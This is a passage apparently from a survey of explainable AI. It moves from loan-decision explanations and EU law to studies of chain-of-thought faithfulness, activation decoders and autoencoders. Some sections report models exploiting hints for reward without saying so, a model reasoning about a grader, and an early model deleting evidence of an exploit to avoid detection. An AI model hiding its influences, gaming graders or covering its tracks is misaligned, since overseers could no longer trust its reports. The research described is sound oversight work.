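Here P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if h is true. A positive weight favors h and a negative one favors h′. Adding the weight to the log-odds before the evidence gives the log-odds after it:

log [P(h | e) / P(h′ | e)] = log [P(h) / P(h′)] + woe(h/h′ : e)

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 20%, and 10% of its past borrowers defaulted. An applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €16,000, missed two payments in the past year, and has had the same job for ten years. The table uses invented figures and treats the four facts as independent within each group of borrowers.

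| Fact | Share of defaulters | Share of repayers | Weight for default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting log-odds | | | −2.2 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | 40% | 10% | +1.4 |
| Debt above half of income | 60% | 30% | +0.7 |
| Income below €35,000 | 45% | 30% | +0.4 |
| Ten years or more in the same job | 20% | 40% | −0.7 |
| Total | | | −0.4 |

A total of −0.4 means a 40% chance of default, so the lender refuses the loan. The missed payments counted most against the applicant, and the steady job counted in favor. A fact that is equally common in both groups, such as having a bank account, would have a weight of zero and drop out of the explanation. Comparing the groups therefore leaves out some of the less relevant facts, as people expect an explanation to do.

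Keeping the starting log-odds in a separate row helps prevent the common mistake of neglecting the base rate. Only one borrower in ten defaults, so although the four facts together multiply the applicant's odds of default by six, the model still gives the applicant a 60% chance of repaying. Someone who saw only the sixfold increase might conclude that the applicant would probably default. A full explanation also has to mention the lender's 20% limit, because the refusal depends on it as well as on the evidence.

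The method works by elimination when there are more than two possible outcomes. A medical explanation might first contrast viral with bacterial diseases, then one virus with the others. When there are too many inputs to list, the method gives one weight to each group of related inputs.

Low incomes and high debts tend to go together in real data, so the method calculates each weight given the facts already counted. The total stays the same, but the individual weights depend on the order in which the facts are counted, so a lender could make the debt look less important by counting income first. The method also works on opaque models, but it has to estimate their probabilities from data, which makes the result a post-hoc explanation.

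Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested a tool based on the method in interviews with ten machine learning practitioners. Most used it successfully, though some struggled with the idea of starting probabilities. Loan applicants would probably struggle more, so it may be best for somebody else to write the gist for them from the table.

### Counterfactual explanations

The table explains the refusal but doesn't tell the applicant what to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations that describe how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to change. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it if their income had been £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.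 A company can provide these explanations without revealing how its model works.

Ideally, a counterfactual changes as little as possible. To find one, a program searches for the altered input x′ that minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the output the person wants, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets how much reaching y′ matters compared with staying close to x, and the program raises it until the output is close enough to y′. So that euros and years are comparable, the distance can divide each change by the amount sₖ by which that input typically varies:

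d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / sₖ

In the loan example, the applicant's debt is 53% of income. Paying off €1,000 would reduce this to 50% and lower the estimated risk to 16%. A year without missed payments would lower the risk to 10%. Either change would be enough for approval. If debt typically varies by 15 percentage points of income and missed payments by one, the distances for the two changes are about 0.2 and 2. The search therefore returns the change in debt: "If you had owed €15,000 instead of €16,000, you would have received the loan."

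Deleting a row of the table would not give these results. Without the row for missed payments, the risk would be 14%. A clean record lowers it to 10%, because 90% of repayers have one, compared with 60% of defaulters.

A correct counterfactual can still be useless as advice. The applicant can't undo the missed payments, so a counterfactual that changes them only helps the applicant understand the decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest considering how changeable each fact is and offering several different counterfactuals, not just the closest.

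Advice can also go wrong because changing one fact can change others. If income rose to €35,000 and everything else stayed constant, the estimated risk would fall only to 26%, and the lender would still refuse. But the same raise would also reduce the debt from 53% to 46% of income, and the estimated risk would then fall to 9%. Telling the applicant that a higher income would not have helped would therefore be wrong, even though it is correct when only the income variable changes. To avoid this, Wachter and colleagues propose working out related changes together, such as a new income and the new career that would bring it.

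With images, the smallest change that alters a model's output may mean nothing to a person. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that counterfactual explanations of deep networks produce adversarial examples, inputs whose barely noticeable changes alter the output. The closest X-ray to which the model gives a different arthritis grade might differ only by a faint scatter of pixels. In a concept bottleneck model, the program could search over concept values instead and return something like "if the joint space had been wider". That explanation would be accurate only if the joint-space variable carried no information about anything else.

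Like a correction in a concept bottleneck model, even a usable counterfactual shows only how the model's output would change. Paying off €1,000 would change the lender's decision but might not make the applicant a safer borrower. The advice also applies only to the current model, which the lender may have replaced by the time the applicant reapplies.

### Cues that people can hear

Loan applicants already know what income and debt are. Most people can't read anything from the raw data of a sound recording. Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, dealt with this problem in a network called RexNet, which recognizes eight emotions in recordings of actors reading neutral sentences. It produces three kinds of explanation:

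- A *saliency bar* marks the moments that mattered most. For a contrast between anger and happiness, RexNet multiplies each moment's importance for anger by one minus its importance for happiness, so moments that matter equally for both fade.
- A *counterfactual voice* is the same speaker saying the same words with a different emotion.
- *Cues* compare the two voices in everyday terms: shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and pauses. An angry voice, for example, is typically shriller, louder and slower than a happy one, with more pauses and a similar pitch.

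RexNet's initial predictions were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the ordinary network it was built on, and it got 71.9% of the cue comparisons right. A classifier recognized the intended emotion in only 30.7% of its synthetic voices, so Zhang and Lim used real recordings of the same actors when they tested the explanations on people.

Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who never played a clip. Each participant received one of five versions: no explanation, the saliency bar, counterfactual voices, voices with cues, or all three together. After eight practice clips, participants judged the emotion in 16 more without seeing RexNet's prediction. They could spread their confidence over several emotions, and the researchers measured how much went to the right one.

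Voices with cues helped significantly more than no explanation (p = 0.0007). Voices alone helped less clearly (p = 0.016, above the study's strict threshold of 0.005). The saliency bar didn't help, and adding it to the voices and cues cancelled their benefit, perhaps because participants had too much to take in. Yet participants rated the full combination as more helpful than no explanation. In an earlier study with 14 people, one participant thought the bar showed changes in the speaker's tone.

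These results are good evidence that familiar references help people recognize an emotion, but weaker evidence that the explanations helped them understand RexNet. The counterfactual voices were real recordings with known emotions, so participants could match them to the clip by ear, as one described doing. The researchers also chose only clips that RexNet had classified correctly and explained coherently, so the experiment can't show whether the cues would help people notice a mistake.

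### Explanations that fit the task

In *May AI?*, Koch, Lucero and colleagues (2019) tested explanations during creative work. Their system, MayAI, suggests images for mood boards, the collages designers make early in a project. It describes a board by its main color, saturation, lightness, the orientation of its images, and the distance between its two main colors. It then chooses features for the next image, learning from the suggestions the designer accepts or rejects. To explain a suggestion, it describes in words one feature that is easy to see in both the image and the board.

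Sixteen professional designers each made one board with MayAI's suggestions and one without, and 14 preferred working with the suggestions. Only six noticed the explanations, though, and most designers considered them unnecessary. They had subtler reasons for liking an image, so a remark about its color added little, even though the color was why it had been suggested. Designers reacted more to a question that sometimes came up in MayAI, about whether they had added an image for content, harmony or contrast. Some said it made them reflect, while others felt criticized.

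This study supports suggestions that adapt to the task but gives little support to the explanations that came with them. Its results don't support Koch and Fortes Rey's later claim that it had shown the explanations to be very valuable.

Naveed and colleagues based their explanations on how readers reason instead. They used two ChatGPT prompts to generate explanations of fake product reviews, which 166 people then compared with highlighted words. In the first prompt, they asked ChatGPT to classify a review, name at least two or three cues, and describe how a person would perceive each cue and why it mattered. In the second, they provided that output without the review and asked for a convincing explanation that a shopper could quickly understand. For one fake review, the resulting explanation mentioned that the writer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and as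 a birthday present for a son.

On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (worded explanation much better), ratings averaged 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.20 for support with decisions, and 0.83 for low mental effort. These differences are large, but answers about satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, so the separate scales mostly measured one general preference. The highlights also came from a different classifier, so the comparison varied both the type of explanation and the system being explained.

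The cues readers rely on can be wrong too. The people Naveed and colleagues interviewed tended to trust short, plain reviews and to suspect long, polished ones. One admitted that plain wording had misled them about a fake review. An explanation that used the same cues would feel right to such a reader even when the classification was wrong.

### When an explanation is true but useless, or useful but loosely tied to the model

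Naveed and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which an explanation can be faithful to the model but meaningless to its reader, or make sense to the reader without any guarantee that it reflects what the model did. MayAI's remarks about color were true but of little use. The review explanations were popular, but the researchers designed the prompt to follow people's reasoning rather than the classifier's. They propose judging explanations both by whether people can use them to check the model's procedure and by whether they connect the decision to evidence people can assess.

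They also hold that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision. That is reasonable for shoppers, who can check the review for the contradiction about the presents. If it is there, they have a good reason to distrust the review, whatever the classifier relied on. A refused loan applicant, however, can check how much she owes but not whether the debt led to the refusal. If she contests the decision based on a sensible reason that the model never used, she will be disputing the wrong thing.

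A fake-review detector could avoid the dilemma by predicting from the cues the reader uses, with a separate variable for each, such as contradictory stories or sales language. Building it would also test those cues, because the detector would be less accurate if they were poor signs of a fake.

### Which simplifications stay true

Any explanation short enough to use leaves something out. The loan example shows that some shortcuts are harmless and others make the explanation false.

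| Shortcut | What the lender might write | Is it true of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the largest part | "Your missed payments counted most against you." | Yes |
| Adding parts together | "Your income and debt together counted for somewhat less." | Yes, +1.1 against +1.4 |
| Rounding | "Your estimated risk was well above our limit." | Yes, 40% against 20% |
| Rounding across a boundary | "You would probably default." | No, repayment was more likely |
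| Dropping what offset the rest | "Nothing in your record counted in your favor." | No, the steady job did |
| Renaming a variable | "You are careless with money." | No, the variable records missed payments, whatever their cause |
| Dropping the conditions | "Pay off €1,000 and you will get the loan." | No, only if the model and all other facts stay the same |

The harmless shortcuts lose precision, but the reader would still be right about which way a change would move the output and which side of the limit the estimate is on. The other shortcuts would lead the reader to expect something the model doesn't do. Judging shortcuts this way is a looser version of the agreement test that Madsen and colleagues apply to exact explanations.

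An explanation can mislead by leaving things out, even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the model also used the applicant's postcode, and it counted more heavily than the debt. The lender might still give a correct counterfactual about debt without mentioning the postcode, and the applicant would miss the best ground for a complaint. The lender has an interest in which counterfactual it gives. One remedy is to require lenders to disclose the largest contributions to the decision along with any advice. US credit rules go some way toward this, since Broniatowski notes that they require creditors to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

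### What EU law requires

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU has since recognized one, in case C-203/22, decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient.

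The Court ruled that a person in this position can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrets must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

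A list of coefficients would not meet this standard because the customer couldn't understand it. Neither would a persuasive story about factors the model didn't use, because it wouldn't describe what the company did. The ruling doesn't specify how many factors an explanation must include, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of selective counterfactuals.

The ruling concerns decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Someone who believes that such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organization using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements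 of the decision itself. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. But the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Because Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, people probably can't rely on it before December 2027. But a court might treat it as already in force, because it is in a separate chapter from the main high-risk duties. Until that is settled, a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who consulted a model may have a weaker claim to an explanation than one rejected by the model alone.

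## Explanations a language model gives in its own words

A recruiter who screens applications with a language model can ask it why it rejected someone and get an answer in full sentences, at whatever length they request. This kind of explanation is easier to fit to its reader than any other, because the model can use the reader's own terms, compare the rejected applicant with a successful one, and answer follow-up questions.

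A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by choosing likely next tokens. "The applicant lacked management experience" is a likely sentence after a rejection, whether or not experience affected the decision. Readers may not notice when such an explanation is wrong. Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that people grasp the meaning of text so easily that they overestimate how well they understand it, and that they fill gaps in an explanation from their own knowledge of the world. An explanation given as a list of pixel positions is more obviously incomplete.

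### One answer explained in three ways

Suppose a language model gets a multiple-choice question about a patient with anemia and numb feet. Which vitamin is the patient most likely to lack? The model normally picks C, vitamin B12, which is correct. When someone adds the note "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B", it picks B, folate. Three kinds of text might then explain the answer:

| Kind of text | Where it comes from | What it might be |
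|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | The model writes it, then answers | "Anemia is typical of folate deficiency, which can sometimes affect the nerves." |
| Justification afterwards | A user asks the model why it chose B | "The patient's anemia pointed to folate." |
| Description of activations | Another model receives activations from inside the first one | "The text is moving toward an option that an expert endorsed." |

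The reasoning a model writes before its answer, usually called a chain of thought, is part of the computation in the sense that the model processes it while producing the answer. Changing the reasoning can therefore change the answer. But the professor's note is also in the prompt, so it can influence the answer directly or shape the reasoning without appearing in it.

A justification written after an answer can't have affected it. The model could still draw on the activations that led to the answer, so an accurate account is possible, but ordinary training does little to encourage one. A language model also writes the description of activations and can invent details in it, even though the description sounds like the most direct evidence because it starts from the model's internal variables.

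### Testing written reasoning with hints

Researchers can't list everything that influenced a language model's answer, but they can add one influence themselves and check whether its written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They put misleading cues in prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning never mentioned the cues.

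Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Later models learned to produce long reasoning through reinforcement learning, and Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether this reasoning was more faithful in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they leveled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

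Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. A case counted only if the model switched to the answer that the hint suggested. Young then judged the reasoning in two ways. In the first, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, Young accepted any reasoning that contained telltale words, such as "professor", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

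| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to words and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
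| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two judgments of the professor hint differ by 43 percentage points, even though they assess the same reasoning. A model can mention a hint without describing how it affected the answer. In the vitamin example, the model might write "The professor suggests folate, but let me check the symptoms" and then argue for folate from the anemia alone. A reader would see the professor mentioned but conclude that the model chose folate because of the symptoms.

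Sonnet's ratings ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate that Chen, Benton and colleagues found. This is weak evidence of improvement, because Young's hints were more obvious, the judge was probably more lenient, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

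By a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which left little reason for the final answer to include anything else. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

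### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short explanation can't include every influence on a computation spread across billions of numbers, so it may omit the hint and still accurately describe part of what the model did.

They took reasoning that failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the reasoning. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, x the question, x_h the question with the hint, and c and c_h the reasoning written without and with it, then

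direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the model normally gives folate a probability of 5%. Adding the professor's note but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 20%, a direct effect of 15 percentage points. Removing the note but keeping the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability to 60%, an indirect effect of 55 points. In this example, most of the professor's influence comes through the reasoning, although the reasoning never mentions a professor. In three small models, the indirect effect of a professor's opinion was reliably different from zero on every set of questions.

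Zaman and Srivastava also sampled reasoning repeatedly. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the others stayed below 50%. More attempts barely raised these models' chance of mentioning the hint when it was in metadata or consisted of black squares marking the answers. The language model that checked for mentions found only 31% of them, so the researchers repeated the three-dots test on reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

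These experiments are good evidence that written reasoning helps produce the answer. They are less reassuring for a reader who asks "Why folate rather than B12?", because the true answer is the professor's note. An explanation that leaves out the note is misleading, just as the lender's was when it didn't mention the postcode. If the model mentions the note in only one of 16 attempts, someone who reads a different attempt won't learn about it. The hint tests cover only the cause that the researchers planted, so even a perfect score would leave the rest of the reasoning untested.

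### Asking for reasons afterwards

When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one. This method is correct, but circuit tracing had found that the model used an estimate and a lookup instead.

Like *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) raises concerns about hints. It cites cases in which models used a hint in a question but wrote that they saw none. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured something close to a justification on request. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", then asked whether its answer would change without the hint. They chose the questions so that the answer changed in about half of them,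 but the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. It named the right new answer for 10.3% of the questions on which its answer did change.

This is a prediction about a different prompt rather than an explanation of a past answer, but a user who asks "Did the professor's note affect you?" needs the same information. A model that nearly always answers "no" would sound confident in its medical reasoning but often be wrong about where its answer came from.

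### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Activations are lists of numbers, so nobody can look at one, write down the correct description and train a model to reproduce it. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead trained a language model, the decoder, on activations paired with questions and answers. The activations came from conversations in which the assistant had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, so those instructions supplied the right answers to questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

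Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts with known labels, such as whether a film review is positive, and had the decoder predict the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. To give the decoder an activation v, they put a placeholder token in its prompt and changed the activation h at that position:

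h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The vertical bars mean length, so the formula scales v to the same length as h and then adds it. Training a decoder for Qwen3-8B took only the equivalent of ten hours on one high-end chip.

The researchers then tested the decoders on information that wasn't in the prompt. In one test, a model had learned to give clues to a secret word without ever stating it. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examined the model's internals. In another, models had learned the tastes of invented people, and the decoder received only the activations for a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". It correctly named a favorite food, sport or other fact about 14% of the time for the models with public weights and 35% of the time for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The decoders can recover some information from activations, but most of their answers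 in these tests were wrong. Their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty, so a wrong guess looks much like a right answer.

#### The decoder's own knowledge

A decoder can also answer correctly without relying on the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared a LatentQA decoder with a model that received only the original text and the question. On six sets of factual questions, such as naming a country's currency, both were right 64% of the time when the model was Llama 3.1 8B. Good scores on such questions therefore don't show that the decoder learned anything from the activations beyond what the prompt contained.

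They next taught one model facts about fictional people, using made-up names and made-up foods, sports and countries. The decoder, which had never seen these facts, recovered none of them. When they instead taught the facts only to the decoder, its answers matched them 12–45% of the time. Some matches could be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but none could have come from knowledge in the model under study.

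The vitamin example has the same weakness. A decoder might reconstruct the professor's note from the activations and write a sensible sentence about deferring to experts. That sentence would show that the note was in the prompt, which the user already knew, but not whether the note changed the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this kind of reconstruction a major obstacle to evaluating decoders. It proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers and positions, but predicts that these will only partly solve the problem.

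#### Using experiments as the answer key

Li, Guo and colleagues determined the correct answers by running experiments on the model. For the hint questions, they ran Qwen3-8B with and without the hint, then trained a copy of it to predict the result. On new questions, the copy correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be 83.4% of the time. A Llama model with the same training did so 58.1% of the time, and Qwen without the training did so 8.9% of the time.

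They also trained models to predict what happens when an activation from one prompt replaces one in another. The copy of Qwen was exactly right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama. In a third task, models described what activates features from a sparse autoencoder. The best ones scored about 77 out of 100 for agreement with existing labels, while reusing the label of the most similar known feature scored 58.5.

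Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. For hints, one likely reason is that a copy of Qwen tends to choose the same answer as Qwen when it ignores the hint, so it can partly predict the result by answering the question again. Its explanations would still be useful, but the copy wouldn't need to examine its own workings to produce them. The test of feature descriptions is less reliable because it compares them with existing labels, which are often inaccurate. The researchers found noise in these labels and recommend checking the explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

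The hint result is the most encouraging for users because it concerns something they might ask. But it comes from only one format of hint, which the training questions also used. Nobody has shown that the copy would be as accurate in explaining a rejected job application, where there are too many possible influences to list and test in advance.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

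Natural language autoencoders do without an answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. One language model turns an activation h into a description z, and another turns the description back into an activation, AR(z). Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

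loss = average of |h − AR(z)|²

Suppose an activation is (3, 1). If the second model rebuilds (2.8, 1.1) from one description and (1, 2) from another, the losses are 0.05 and 5, so training favors the first description. The describing model can use any words, so its descriptions may include something researchers hadn't thought to ask about.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that Anthropic already uses these descriptions to audit models before release. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found descriptions of the model reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the output mentioned one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit it had written, and the descriptions presented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

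*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. The words only have to contain enough information for the second model to rebuild the numbers. Repeating the prompt word for word might allow a very good reconstruction without explaining anything. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did.

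The descriptions also contain false details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the 2002 Directors Guild of America Awards, hosted by Carl Reiner. A description might mention only an award ceremony, or it might fluently name the wrong host. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that in the original Anthropic work, the rate of false claims about the prompt did not fall with training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Chen found that longer training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also added more unsupported details. To address this, Chen trained the describer on the whole range of activations that could fit a description, instead of a single reconstruction. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

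For a more direct correction, Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as a judge to reward true claims about the text and penalize false ones in the last 50 rounds of training. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can also check only claims about the text. Auditors most want to trust claims about the motives of the model being explained, such as avoiding detection, but the judge has no passage to compare those claims with.

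#### What the descriptions add

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations therefore held information that the model didn't use when it answered from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either the text or the descriptions, so a stronger model could do these tasks without the descriptions.

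They also tested whether descriptions reveal the effect of a hint. Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions with a black square next to the right option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to determine whether the square was the cause from a description of the activation at the square. Scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then stopped improving. Adding layers, positions and the reward for true claims did not help.

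One explanation they offer is that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite later work by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several tools for reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behavior. If that holds more widely, it seriously limits human-centered explanation, because "Why folate rather than B12?" is a question about what would have happened otherwise. But a user who suspects that the professor's note influenced the answer can delete the note and ask the question again. Descriptions of activations may therefore be more useful for suggesting what to test than as a substitute for testing.

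### Explanation as a conversation

In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Ought to Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose *agentic interpretability*, in which a model actively helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation. The model keeps track of what the person already knows and where they are confused, and adapts its explanations to fit. The researchers compare the model to a teacher who succeeds only if the student understands. They hope that people could learn concepts this way that no human has yet formed. Hewitt and Kim had also proposed inventing new words to address this problem.

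The proposal accounts for what people expect of explanations. A user could ask why the model chose folate, say that the numb feet seem to suggest a different answer, and get a response about that symptom. But the proposal makes evaluation difficult, because the person's replies are part of the method. Two people could have different conversations with the same model and form different ideas of how it works.

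A model could mislead the person questioning it, and keeping track of that person's beliefs would help it do so. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They say the approach gives up some completeness in return for interaction and is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive. They intend it for cooperative models, alongside methods that inspect a network directly. They also suggest combining the two by altering a model's internal activity while discussing the effects with it, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery.

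That reply deals with deliberate deception, but a more ordinary problem remains. Qwen3-8B's errors about its hints did not require any intent to deceive. A cooperative model that explained itself just as poorly could answer every follow-up question about anemia and nerves, in words suited to the user's knowledge, without ever mentioning the professor, and each answer would make the medical explanation more convincing.

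In a conversation, the user can ask the model for a prediction and test it, a protection that a fixed explanation lacks. If the model answers that it would still choose folate without the professor's note, the user can ask again in a new conversation without the note and see whether it does.

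## Whether people understand more and decide better

A user who repeats the vitamin question without the professor's note is checking the model's answer. Designers add explanations partly to make such checks easier, so that people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Experiments on whether this works have had mixed results, in part because researchers measure different things.

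### What an experiment can measure

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the apartment-price experiment in which people saw a model with two features or eight. Their paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, defines several outcomes exactly. Below, m is the model's estimate of a price.

- *Predicting the output.* A participant guesses what the model will estimate, and the error is the distance between that guess and m.
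- *Spotting errors.* On apartments that the model badly misprices, researchers measure how far the participant's own estimate departs from m. A large distance is good here, though on ordinary apartments it usually makes the estimate worse.
- *Appropriate reliance.* People rely on a model appropriately when they accept its advice if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. A related measure, weight of advice, is |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ and u₂ are the participant's estimates before and after seeing m. Someone who moves from $600,000 to $700,000 after seeing an estimate of $800,000 has a weight of 0.5. This shows how much people rely on the model, but not whether they should.
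- *Joint accuracy.* Researchers compare the decisions of people who have the model's help with those of people alone and of the model alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, use the term complementary performance for teams that beat both.
- *Stated trust.* Participants rate their confidence in the model on a questionnaire.

People can come to trust a model more while making less accurate decisions with it. In a hypothetical example, bank staff decide 100 loan applications with advice from a model that is correct on 80 of them. They can only approve or deny each loan, so they always decide correctly when they reject wrong advice.

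| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 82 |
| Average trust (1–5) | 3.4 | 4.1 |

The explanations made the staff readier to agree with everything. They gained four correct decisions where the model was right and lost six where it was wrong. In general,

joint accuracy = q × A + (1 − q) × R

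where q is the model's accuracy, A is the share of right advice that people accept, and R is the share of wrong advice that they reject. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same change in behavior would raise joint accuracy from about 89% to 92%, even though the staff had become worse at catching mistakes. (The model alone would have scored 95%.) A single accuracy figure can therefore hide what an explanation did. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring how well people recover from the model's errors, alongside their confidence and trust.

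People can also understand a model better without making better decisions. In *Transferable XAI* (2026), a study with 400 participants, those who had received explanations estimated a system's output more accurately. But Bansal and colleagues warn that tests of this kind can favor a different option than tests of the final decision. In the apartment experiment, for example, the people who were best at guessing the model's output used its advice no better than anyone else.

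### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose scheme *XALIGN* summarizes, divide evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do:

- A *functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a stand-in for usefulness, such as the number of conditions in a rule.
- A *human-grounded* evaluation gives people a simplified task. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this when they had laypeople guess a scene classifier's output from lists of concepts.
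- An *application-grounded* evaluation has the intended users do the real task, or something close to it.

Each level requires more resources than the one before and provides more evidence about actual use. But a realistic task doesn't guarantee a strong test. In an evaluation close to the application-grounded level, three specialists used XALIGN, a tool that displays several explanations of one model side by side, to interpret explanations on a real dataset. They found the tool useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, but a human-grounded experiment that counts correct decisions by hundreds of laypeople may be better evidence on that point than the opinions of three experts.

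### How often researchers test explanations on people

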